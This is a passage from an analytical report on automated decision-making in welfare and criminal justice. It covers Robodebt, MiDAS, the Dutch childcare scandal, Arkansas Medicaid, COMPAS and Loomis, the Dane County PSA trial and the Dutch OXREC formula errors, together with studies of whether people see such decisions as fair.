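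The tribunal's privacy rules made this easier. In a 2024 Federal Court of Australia speech, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, Justice Emilius Kyrou explained that the first level of the tribunal heard these cases in private, with only the applicant present, and didn't publish its decisions. So a person who received a letter in 2018 couldn't easily find out that someone with the same problem had won in 2017. The department knew about these decisions because it was a party to every case. It could have appealed its losses to the tribunal's second level and eventually to court, where a judge would have settled the question publicly.

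The department neither followed the rulings nor appealed against them. The Federal Court later concluded that doing either could have spared many people financial hardship and distress, in a passage that the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the senior official in charge of internal reviews admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read an important 2017 decision that these debts were not legally enforceable. Her staff were reviewing people's debts at the time.

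A single program may be easy to correct, but that only helps if the agency treats a lost case as evidence that the rule may be wrong. Only a small share of people appeal, so an agency that pays those who win but leaves the rule unchanged can keep most of the money even if it loses every case.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, didn't stop the scheme either. The Ombudsman reported on it in 2017, but the Royal Commission found that the report had been obtained through deception involving the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. The minister then used the report to defend the scheme.

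The government agreed to stop raising debts from averaging alone only after Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken to pay an alleged debt, challenged the debt in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. It announced the change on November 19, 2019, and eight days later conceded in court that her debt had no proper basis. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* attributes the end of the scheme to the court's finding that it was unlawful, but the judge made the orders with both sides' consent. The government had avoided a contested ruling for more than four years and conceded when one was close.

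### What ministers and officials knew

In late 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required Centrelink to consider what people actually earned or received in each fortnight. A policy adviser warned at the same time that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong.

A briefing in February 2015 told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, that the scheme would need a change in the law. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging or legal risk, and it falsely stated that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income. Cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the paperwork no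 longer mentioned the legal problem. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

What officials knew also affected how much victims could claim. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved a $112 million settlement, on top of the refunds the government had promised. He called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but he found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful, and he thought a "stuff-up" was usually a likelier explanation than a conspiracy.

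The Royal Commission, which reported in 2023, made public many thousands of documents, many of which had not come out in the class action. These documents allowed the victims to add a claim for misfeasance in public office. That claim requires proof that an official knew, or was recklessly indifferent to the risk, that an act was unlawful and would cause harm. In June 2026, Justice Beach approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million. He thought the misfeasance claim was stronger for the years from 2017, when the problems had become apparent. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether any particular official had committed the tort.

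Up to $475 million of that money is compensation. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people will share it, which is an average of about $3,500 each after the litigation funder takes its $35 million. Those who repaid money they didn't owe can take $1,750 without proving further loss, or apply for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, well above the savings Cabinet had expected.

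### Where the fault lay in Michigan, the Netherlands and Arkansas

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Australia and let software decide that people had committed fraud. Its system, MiDAS, went live in October 2013 and compared claimants' reports with employers' filings. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the system could find fraud automatically. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state took wages and tax refunds to collect it. Claimants also alleged that MiDAS spread their quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did over fortnights.

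The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the automated fraud findings and reversed 93% of them. A wider review found that 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which a person had played some part. Even 44% is a terrible error rate for fraud findings. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so we can't tell from the difference in error rates how much the people helped.

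Bad data and poor matching caused some of these errors. The more basic fault was that managers let the program conclude that claimants had committed fraud without evidence of intent. Fraud requires intent, and neither a payroll mismatch nor an unanswered questionnaire shows what a claimant intended. Michigan's Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could sue the state for damages over the denial of due process, and the state agreed that year to pay US$20 million.

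In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used software mainly to choose whom to investigate. From 2013 a model scored benefit applications for risk, and officials checked the ones with high scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials were not told why the model had flagged a file, so they could easily approach it expecting to find fraud.

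Software played a much smaller part in what happened next. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. For example, a family with €10,000 in costs might receive €9,000 in benefit and owe the remaining €1,000. If they paid only €900, they could have to repay all €9,000. Officials also denied ordinary repayment plans to parents they labelled deliberately or grossly negligent.

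The highest Dutch administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so parents who appealed generally lost. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that the affected parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and it criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. A fairer risk model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but the families it selected would still have faced ruinous demands. Many parents also came under suspicion without being selected by the model, because fraud teams investigated whole childcare agencies at once.

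Arkansas is the clearest case of faulty code. Its Medicaid program pays for carers who help disabled people at home with tasks like washing and eating. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and set their weekly hours of care using their own judgment. The state then had the nurses fill in a long questionnaire and let an algorithm sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32.

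Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the litigation revealed the errors. The company that set up the software had left out a factor for diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy, an error that affected hundreds of people. Disabled people had no realistic way to find such mistakes on their own. Dobbs could tell that 32 hours wasn't enough, but not that the program had mishandled her diagnosis. Lawyers in Idaho had faced a similar problem in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, where the central question was what the state had to explain.

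Even in Arkansas, correcting the code would not have solved every problem. The nurse who saw that the hours were too low had no power to raise them. The state had also adopted the new method without properly telling the public what it would do. The courts blocked it for that reason, not because it was inaccurate, and could have done the same if the code had no bugs.

Testers would probably have caught the errors in Arkansas by comparing the program's answers with hand calculations. Someone in Michigan needed to ask what counts as evidence of fraud. The Dutch parents needed a proportionate law, or judges willing to read the existing one that way sooner, and better software could not have provided either. In Australia, officials already had the right legal advice, but the Cabinet proposal left it out.

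### A case with a proper comparison

Few welfare systems have been evaluated in a way that could show automation working well. One exception is Novissi, an emergency cash program that Togo launched during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government had no register of poor people in rural areas, so it worked with the charity GiveDirectly to estimate each person's poverty from mobile phone records, using a machine-learning model. It then sent money by phone to the people the model estimated to be poorest.

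*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) compared the model's selections with survey data on people's living standards. The model wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer poor people than the government's other realistic options, which selected people by where they lived. It wrongly excluded 9–35% more than methods using a comprehensive social register would have, but Togo didn't have a register and couldn't have built one in time.

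Togo's use of the model counts as acceptable because the researchers measured its errors and compared them with those of the government's alternatives. The model still missed many poor people, and nobody without a phone could benefit, but the people it missed did not receive a fraud finding or a bill. Togo was also using predictions to ration emergency aid, so the results offer little support for using a similar model to decide whether Joan Petrie has met the conditions for a benefit the law already promises her.

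### Australia after Robodebt

Australia has since had the opposite problem from Robodebt, because it did not update its software when the law changed. The Targeted Compliance Framework can suspend or cancel the payments of unemployed people who miss required appointments or job-search tasks. A 2022 change to the law required decision-makers to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* investigated why the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had not put the change into its policies and computer systems, even though the department had developed the legislation.

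The Shepparton News reports that the Ombudsman found the framework had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. Many then had to produce detailed old documents to get their money back. Making people supply the proof to correct a government mistake was also one of Robodebt's worst features.

The real number may be much larger than 964. In March 2025 the department paused more penalties because of failures that the welfare organisation ACOSS says affected more than 10,000 people. Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. The difference between 964 and 310,000 is too big to be a counting error and probably reflects a dispute about which cancellations were legal.

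On October 26, 2026, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations resumed two of the paused penalties. It can again cancel payments when people don't meet a reconnection requirement within four weeks, and suspend payments when they refuse work. It expects to resume the rest in early 2027. The department's secretary had promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* to resume penalties only once the decision-making and computer systems would operate lawfully. The department has also begun using its own data to find people who are probably owed compensation and invite them to claim, so less of the burden falls on them.

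Welfare organisations that advise the department on the framework oppose the return of payment cancellations. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, published by the Antipoverty Centre (2026), they object that the department has not shown how it will prevent more unlawful decisions. They note that more than 80,000 cancellations were made under these rules in one year before the pause, and that people routinely wait more than three hours on the department's phone line for help with unfair penalties. The department consulted on safeguards for its use of technology in September 2026, but these were still a draft when cancellations resumed. The groups also object to penalising unemployed people at all, which no improvement in the software could resolve. Their objection to the timing is harder to dismiss, because the department could have finished the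 safeguards first.

Australia has had a dispute much like the one in Arkansas. An automated tool has been deciding how much funding older people get from Support at Home, a program that helps them keep living in their own homes. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) quotes the independent MP Kate Chaney, who told parliament that for most of a year human decision-makers could not override a result they believed was wrong. She also described people losing support as their health got worse. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government agreed to allow results to be changed, but by Chaney's account only when they are "clearly incorrect".

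A ban on overrides keeps decisions consistent and stops more persistent families from getting more funding. But the government could allow overrides, require a written reason for each one and watch for assessors who use them unusually often. Those records would also show where the tool goes wrong. If assessors kept raising the funding for people with dementia, for example, the tool's designers would know what to examine. A ban produces no such record, and allowing overrides only for clear errors would leave out many smaller errors.

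The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government. It wanted affected people to have a clear path to review, and agencies to publish plain-language explanations and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended considering a body to audit automated decisions. In July 2026, three years after the Commission's report, the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework, as Pollock (2026) reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*. From December 10, 2026, a narrower duty will require privacy policies to include information about automated decisions.

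Australian laws typically treat a decision made by an automated system as if the minister, the head of the department or the agency itself had made it, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). This largely avoids the problem of unauthorised delegation and makes clear who is formally responsible. But the minister may never have heard of the person whose payment stopped, so the law needs other ways to make sure that someone considers the case when it matters.

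On September 7, 2026, without waiting for the government's framework, Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026, which was still before parliament at the last recorded stage. According to the summary of the same name by OPAX (2026), the bill would generally stop agencies from automating decisions that call for discretion. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating, explain automated decisions to the people affected and let a human override the system in high-risk uses. The bill would also give the Ombudsman powers to review and audit, and create a public register of automated systems. At least 23 government agencies were using automated decision-making and only four explicitly disclosed it on their websites, according to a report on the website of Kate Chaney MP (2026).

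Several of these measures would have made Robodebt harder to sustain, though a ban on unlawful automation might have added little, because Robodebt was already unlawful. The register would help only if its entries were detailed enough. An entry reading "Compares tax records with reported income" would have been accurate but would have omitted the averaging. An auditor who could see the formula and compare its results with a few hundred payslips would have had a much better chance of finding the problem. The auditor would also have needed honest answers from the government, which is why the Royal Commission separately recommended a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman with investigations.

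## What did risk scores change in criminal courts?

Robodebt raised debts automatically, and Michigan's system found people guilty of fraud. Criminal courts have mostly used software more cautiously, to give judges a score they can ignore, so the effect of a score depends on what judges do with it. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research, most of it American, and conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

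Most of the debate is about two tools. COMPAS, sold by a company formerly called Northpointe, estimates the risk that someone will commit another crime. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is for bail hearings, where a judge sets the terms for releasing someone awaiting trial.

### From old cases to a number

Designers start with records of people whom courts released. They note what was known about each person at the time, such as age and earlier convictions, and whether the person was later arrested or missed a court date. A statistical method then weights the earlier facts to best fit those outcomes. Most tools in use rely on traditional statistics rather than machine learning. Northpointe kept the COMPAS formula secret, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a simple weighted sum.

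The PSA is simpler still, using nine factors that cover criminal history and age, but not race or gender. Its designers appear to have rounded the statistical weights to whole numbers, so if an earlier missed court date roughly doubled the odds of missing another, it would be worth two points. The points produce a six-level score for missing court, another for new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A separate set of rules combines these results with other considerations, including how much risk the county will tolerate. These rules recommend either cash bail or release without payment, so the judge receives a policy recommendation along with the prediction.

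Someone also has to decide where "high risk" begins. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), the Dutch justice inspectorate examined several tools that the country's probation service uses. On one tool, for men accused or convicted of sexual offences, "high" starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, while on OXREC it starts at 50% for crime in general. A lower threshold may be sensible for a graver crime, but a judge who reads only the word "high" can't tell which threshold was used.

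Researchers usually measure these tools with a statistic called the AUC, which is the chance that a tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. A review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, found values between 0.64 and 0.73, which means they put roughly three pairs in ten in the wrong order. The percentage of correct predictions would be more misleading, because if only 5% of people reoffend, a tool that predicts nobody will is right 95% of the time.

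A tool can also rank people well by risk and still get the size of the risk wrong. If it gives 100 people a 20% chance of reoffending, about 20 of them should reoffend. Statisticians call this calibration, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few studies check it.

### What Eric Loomis couldn't check

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS chart that rated him high on all three of its scales. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community and gave the score as one reason for refusing probation. Loomis got six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

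His appeal led to the best-known ruling on these tools, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and he argued that he couldn't test the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret. He could see 21 questions about his record and their answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times, but not how much each answer counted or how the answers became a number from one to ten. An expert witness said the sentencing judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides also disagreed about what COMPAS did with his gender, and they couldn't settle it because the formula was secret.

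The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis had the same report as the judge, could correct any wrong answers, and could argue that other facts made the score misleading. It also accepted the sentencing judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

That statement helped save the sentence, but it is an awkward defence of the tool. The court had little reason to want a score in the file if it made no difference, and if scores do influence other judges, it matters that defendants can't test them. The judge's account of what he would have done without the score is also weak evidence, because he had already seen the chart when he passed sentence.

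The court did limit how judges may use risk scores. They may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. They must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. But the opinion also lets them use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, which is hard to do without using scores to decide who goes there. Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, though a defendant would struggle to prove which a judge had done.

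Any report with a COMPAS score must now warn the judge in writing that the company has kept the formula secret and that scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. The judge must also be told that researchers in some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk. The remaining warnings are that the tool compares defendants with a national sample, that nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and that its makers didn't develop it for sentencing.

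This information was useful but hard to act on. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk for some minority offenders doesn't learn by how much, and so can't correct the defendant's score. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case, but her own court would have found that difficult. It had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief explaining COMPAS, and she reported that the justices then repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers.

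COMPAS's secret method may not have improved its predictions much. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests did as well as COMPAS.

### A tool nobody had tested on Indigenous prisoners

Canada's Supreme Court took a tougher view of a similar gap in the evidence. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man who had spent decades in prison, objected to the tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. York University's *Ewert v Canada* (2018) explains that a high-risk label can lead to segregation and poorer chances of parole, while low-risk prisoners get better access to rehabilitation programmes.

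The designers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and no research confirmed that the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. The court held by seven votes to two that the prison service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018), prison authorities that use such tools to make decisions about Indigenous prisoners must show that the tools are effective for them.

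The court declared that the service had acted unlawfully by continuing to use the tools without checking them, but it didn't find that Ewert's scores were wrong. The declaration itself changed no one's score, and it came almost two decades after Ewert first complained, as the Yellowhead Institute (2018) notes.

The Canadian approach is still much more useful to the person being scored. Wisconsin also lacked a study showing that COMPAS worked for its own population, and its court responded by requiring a warning with the scores. Loomis would have needed the company's formula and data on thousands of other offenders to show that the tool failed for people like him, while Ewert needed to show only that there was good reason for doubt and that officials had failed to investigate. The difference comes largely from the Canadian statute, so another legislature could copy it without settling any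 argument about statistics.

### Two meanings of a fair score

Two months before the *Loomis* ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants as higher risk, but 23.5% of the white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that a higher-risk rating meant much the same for both races. ProPublica's data somewhat supported this. Among those rated higher risk, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants reoffended.

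Both sides had their numbers right. The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a tool can't satisfy all the usual tests of fairness at once if the groups reoffend at different rates. The reason is an identity, a formula that is true of any tool that sorts people into high and low risk:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk. ProPublica compared FPRs, while Northpointe in effect compared PPVs.

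Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A and 30% of group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and were rated high risk (70% of reoffenders) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone rated high risk (70% of whom reoffend) | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk but don't reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| Everyone who doesn't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
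| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

The tool treats the groups alike in two ways, but a person who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be rated high risk in group A as in the other group. This happens because group A has more reoffenders, so the tool rates more people in that group high risk, and the mistaken high-risk ratings are spread over fewer people who won't reoffend.

In the 2016 version of the paper, Chouldechova traced the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found to this effect. In Broward County, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. COMPAS also missed 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of Black reoffenders, a difference that the reoffending rates alone did not require. Even without that difference, much of the gap in false positive rates would have remained. If 61% of the defendants COMPAS flagged in each group had reoffended,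 and it had missed 37% of reoffenders in each group, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

A man in group A whom the tool has rated high risk may call the score unfair because his file lists 12 arrests when he has had two. He can prove that error, and a court can correct it.

He may instead mean that he won't reoffend. About 150 of the 500 people rated high risk in his group could truthfully say so, but nobody knows which 150. Joan Petrie could prove with a payslip how many hours she had worked in March. His best evidence would be not reoffending while free, and he can't produce it if the judge locks him up because of the score.

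Or he may object that the tool wrongly flags people in his group more than twice as often as people in the other. The court can truthfully reply that 70% of the people flagged in each group reoffend. Neither statement refutes the other. The court could raise the threshold for group A until the false positive rates matched, but it would then miss more of that group's reoffenders, and "high risk" would mean something different for each group. A more accurate tool would reduce the conflict, but only a perfect one would end it. Choosing between these kinds of fairness is a polycentric problem in Fuller's sense, so he would do better to take this complaint to whoever chose the tool and its threshold than to raise it at his own sentencing.

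He still has other good arguments that the identity doesn't rule out. These tools are trained mostly on recorded arrests and convictions, not on all the crimes people commit. If police arrest people in his neighbourhood for things they ignore elsewhere, part of the difference in *p* comes from policing, and nobody can tell from the formula how much. He can also object to what the court does with the score. Chouldechova notes that even an instrument without predictive bias can harm one group disproportionately, depending on how courts use it. A false positive that sends someone to a drug counsellor does much less damage than one that sends him to jail.

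### The gains on paper

The case for risk scores is that judges also make mistakes, possibly worse ones. The strongest evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues studied more than 750,000 defendants in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could cut failures to appear by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to about 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

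Kleinberg and colleagues had to make this estimate without knowing what jailed defendants would have done if released. They used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that cases reach judges more or less by chance. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail, until it had jailed as many people as a stricter judge would. They then counted the missed court dates among the remaining defendants, whose behaviour was on record.

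The estimate assumes that the court follows the algorithm's recommendations. In real courts, a judge sees the score and then decides, and the results have been much less impressive.

Virginia's legislature wanted a tool that would help keep about a quarter of the lowest-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared sentences before and after courts adopted it, and compared defendants just above and below its cut-off. The tool led judges to give shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

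Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency because they blame a 19-year-old less than a 40-year-old. A judge who spares a risky teenager may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that something else mattered more. This also weakens Kleinberg's comparison a little, because some of what looks like bad prediction by judges may be a different view of the decision's purpose. The objection is stronger for sentencing than for bail, where New York law at the time required judges to consider mainly whether the defendant would return to court.

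Kentucky went further and used the score to set a default. From 2011, judges were supposed to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, unless they gave a reason not to. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright compared bail decisions before and after the change and found that it widened the gap between Black and white defendants. Judges in whiter counties changed their decisions more. The power to override a score is supposed to protect people from a bad one, but individual judges were also more likely to use it to reject the lenient default for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar white one.

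### A coin toss in Dane County

The best test so far is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, because chance decided whether the judge saw the PSA's advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyse interim data from 1,891 first hearings. In each, the judge either required cash bail or released the person on a signed promise. The researchers calculated the PSA's recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge in only about half. These figures follow from their counts:

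| | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the PSA's advice raised the judge's rate of agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the advice probably had a real but small effect. It helped some defendants and hurt others, and the overall use of cash bail hardly changed. When shown the advice, the judge still rejected it in about a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient.

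Without randomisation, it would be very hard to tell whether the advice improved the decisions. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants, of whom an unknown number *N* would behave well if released without cash bail. Randomisation makes *N* about the same in both halves. If the unaided judge releases 600 of these *N* people without cash bail and the judge with the score releases 620, they have wrongly demanded cash from *N* − 600 and *N* − 620 people respectively. The judge with the score has therefore made about 20 fewer of these mistakes, whatever *N* is. Researchers can directly count the other kind of mistake, which is releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime.

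Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA left the judge's error rate unchanged. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. Letting a large language model decide would also have been worse, although that result is for a model available in 2024.

An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on the judge. It found hints that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated risky, with no substantial effect on racial differences. It also found that the PSA's advice may be too severe unless a county considers missed hearings and new crimes very harmful. Such a county might reasonably accept more false positives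 than the trial's simple error rate allows for.

These results don't refute Kleinberg's estimate. His team trained a complex model on a very large number of local cases, while the PSA is a nine-item points sheet. The Dane County judge may also have been better than the average New York judge, and the interim data could have missed a small improvement. But the trial tested a tool that courts use, while the potential gains in New York have only been simulated. A better algorithm might not produce those gains in practice either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods, perhaps because a few facts, such as age and criminal record, provide most of the available information.

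### Seven years with the formulas swapped

All of these studies assume that the software calculates the score its designers intended, but a Dutch tool called OXREC did not. It uses 13 facts about a person to estimate their chance of reoffending within two years. Dutch probation officers had to use it whenever they advised prosecutors or courts, and they ran it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. In February 2026 the justice inspectorate revealed that OXREC had not worked correctly since its introduction in 2018.

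The programmers had swapped two formulas. OXREC applied the formula for prisoners to people who weren't in prison, which overstated their risk, and the formula for non-prisoners to prisoners, which understated theirs. It also used the wrong weight for drug problems, 0.512 instead of the published 0.571.

Other faults came from how the service had adapted the tool. OXREC was based on the records of Swedish prisoners between 2001 and 2009, which included whether each person had a migration background. The Dutch service didn't want to use ethnicity, so it stopped asking about migration background, but it didn't recalculate the other weights. It gave everyone 30.75% of the migrant weight, which was the percentage of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. It also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, even people who had one. In a Dutch validation study, the tool's AUC was 0.68, compared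 with 0.75 in Sweden.

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid ran the formula with and without these faults on every possible combination of answers. For crime in general, about 21% of the results fell into the wrong risk category, 14% too low and 7% too high. For violent crime, about 6% did. The share among real defendants could differ, since some combinations of answers are much more common than others.

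Dropping the question about migration didn't remove the risk of discrimination either. OXREC still used a person's income and a score for their neighbourhood, both of which can stand in for ethnicity. The law professor Gijs van Dijck warned about the neighbourhood score in 2020, and the probation service replied that the score had minimal impact on the results. That was a poor defence, because Dutch equality standards allow such a variable only if it substantially improves the tool. The service did not try to measure whether OXREC discriminated.

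OXREC's designers had published the whole formula, so secrecy of the kind at issue in *Loomis* was not to blame. Anyone with the formula and a defendant's answers could have recalculated the score and found that it didn't match. Officers couldn't easily do this because their screens didn't show the weights, and the service had too few software tests to catch the error. A Dutch defendant could have confirmed every answer and still received the wrong percentage, so the check that the Wisconsin court thought gave Loomis a fair chance to challenge his score wouldn't have helped.

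The officers, who were meant to be a safeguard, didn't catch the fault either. They could depart from OXREC's rating if they gave reasons, and their final rating matched it in 78% of cases. That figure doesn't show how often they would have chosen the same rating without the tool, but they saw its score immediately before entering their own judgment, and a training podcast told them that their unaided judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. Some of the five officers the inspectorate interviewed said the score could decide their rating when they were in doubt.

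The probation service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and stopped using OXREC on February 12, 2026. Its officers now check each other's advice instead, and the service hopes to bring the tool back after repairing it. In the government's response, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the minister regretted the errors but said it was impossible to know whether they had changed any officer's advice, let alone a court's decision. Officers had always made the final judgment, and nobody could reconstruct what they would have thought without the score. A repaired OXREC could avoid this problem if officers had to record their own rating before seeing the score.

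## When do people accept a machine's judgment as fair?

Dutch probation officers didn't catch the fault in OXREC, but their involvement may still have made its scores seem fairer. In several recent experiments, people rated decisions by software alone as less fair than those by human judges, but most of that difference disappeared when a human made the final decision. In the largest study, even a brief human review was enough to have this effect.

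### A hearing before a machine

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, had 1,710 Americans read about a man called John Smith, who lost in every story. In one, he was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera that he said had a smudged lens. In another, he was kept in jail until trial because police had found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he got the maximum sentence for manslaughter because a bank teller had died of a heart attack while he was robbing her bank.

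The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, and described both as highly competent. They also varied whether John had a hearing. In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. Finally, they varied whether the decision was interpretable. Interpretable decisions followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor counted, while the others were too complex to describe simply. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

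On average, the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. A repeat with 5,086 people, using only the bail story, found a gap of 0.58 points. In both experiments a hearing raised the ratings by about 0.3 points, and so did an interpretable decision. These average ratings for the bail story follow from the published regression:

| | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
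| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

People evidently saw some point in talking to a machine. But when both the human and the algorithm held a hearing, the gap between their scores was no smaller than when neither did (0.65 points compared with 0.52, an increase that could be due to chance). An algorithm that held a hearing still scored lower than a human who didn't.

The algorithm seemed roughly as fair as a human only when its procedure included a hearing and a clear explanation of the decision, and the human's included neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It could be useful where people are now refused without a hearing or a clear explanation. It would help much less in a court that already provides both, because replacing the judge would still make the procedure seem less fair.

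The gap seems to come mostly from a worry that the algorithm would do the job badly, and less from a feeling that only another human can really listen. Participants also rated whether John felt he had a good chance to make his case, whether the decision-maker understood his perspective and considered all the facts, and how often it would be right. Chen and colleagues estimate that, in the bail experiment, beliefs about voice explained 2% of the gap, understanding 12%, thoroughness 27% and accuracy 29%.

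Evidence that a system is accurate might therefore change people's minds, though the participants had already read that the algorithm was very accurate and still trusted its accuracy less than the human's. The percentages are much weaker evidence than the gap itself, because the researchers could randomly assign the decision-maker but not people's beliefs about it. Someone who simply disliked the algorithm might have rated its accuracy lower too. The calculation assumes that no such effect remained after accounting for people's general trust in legal authorities, an assumption that Chen and colleagues acknowledge nobody can verify.

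### How little the human has to do

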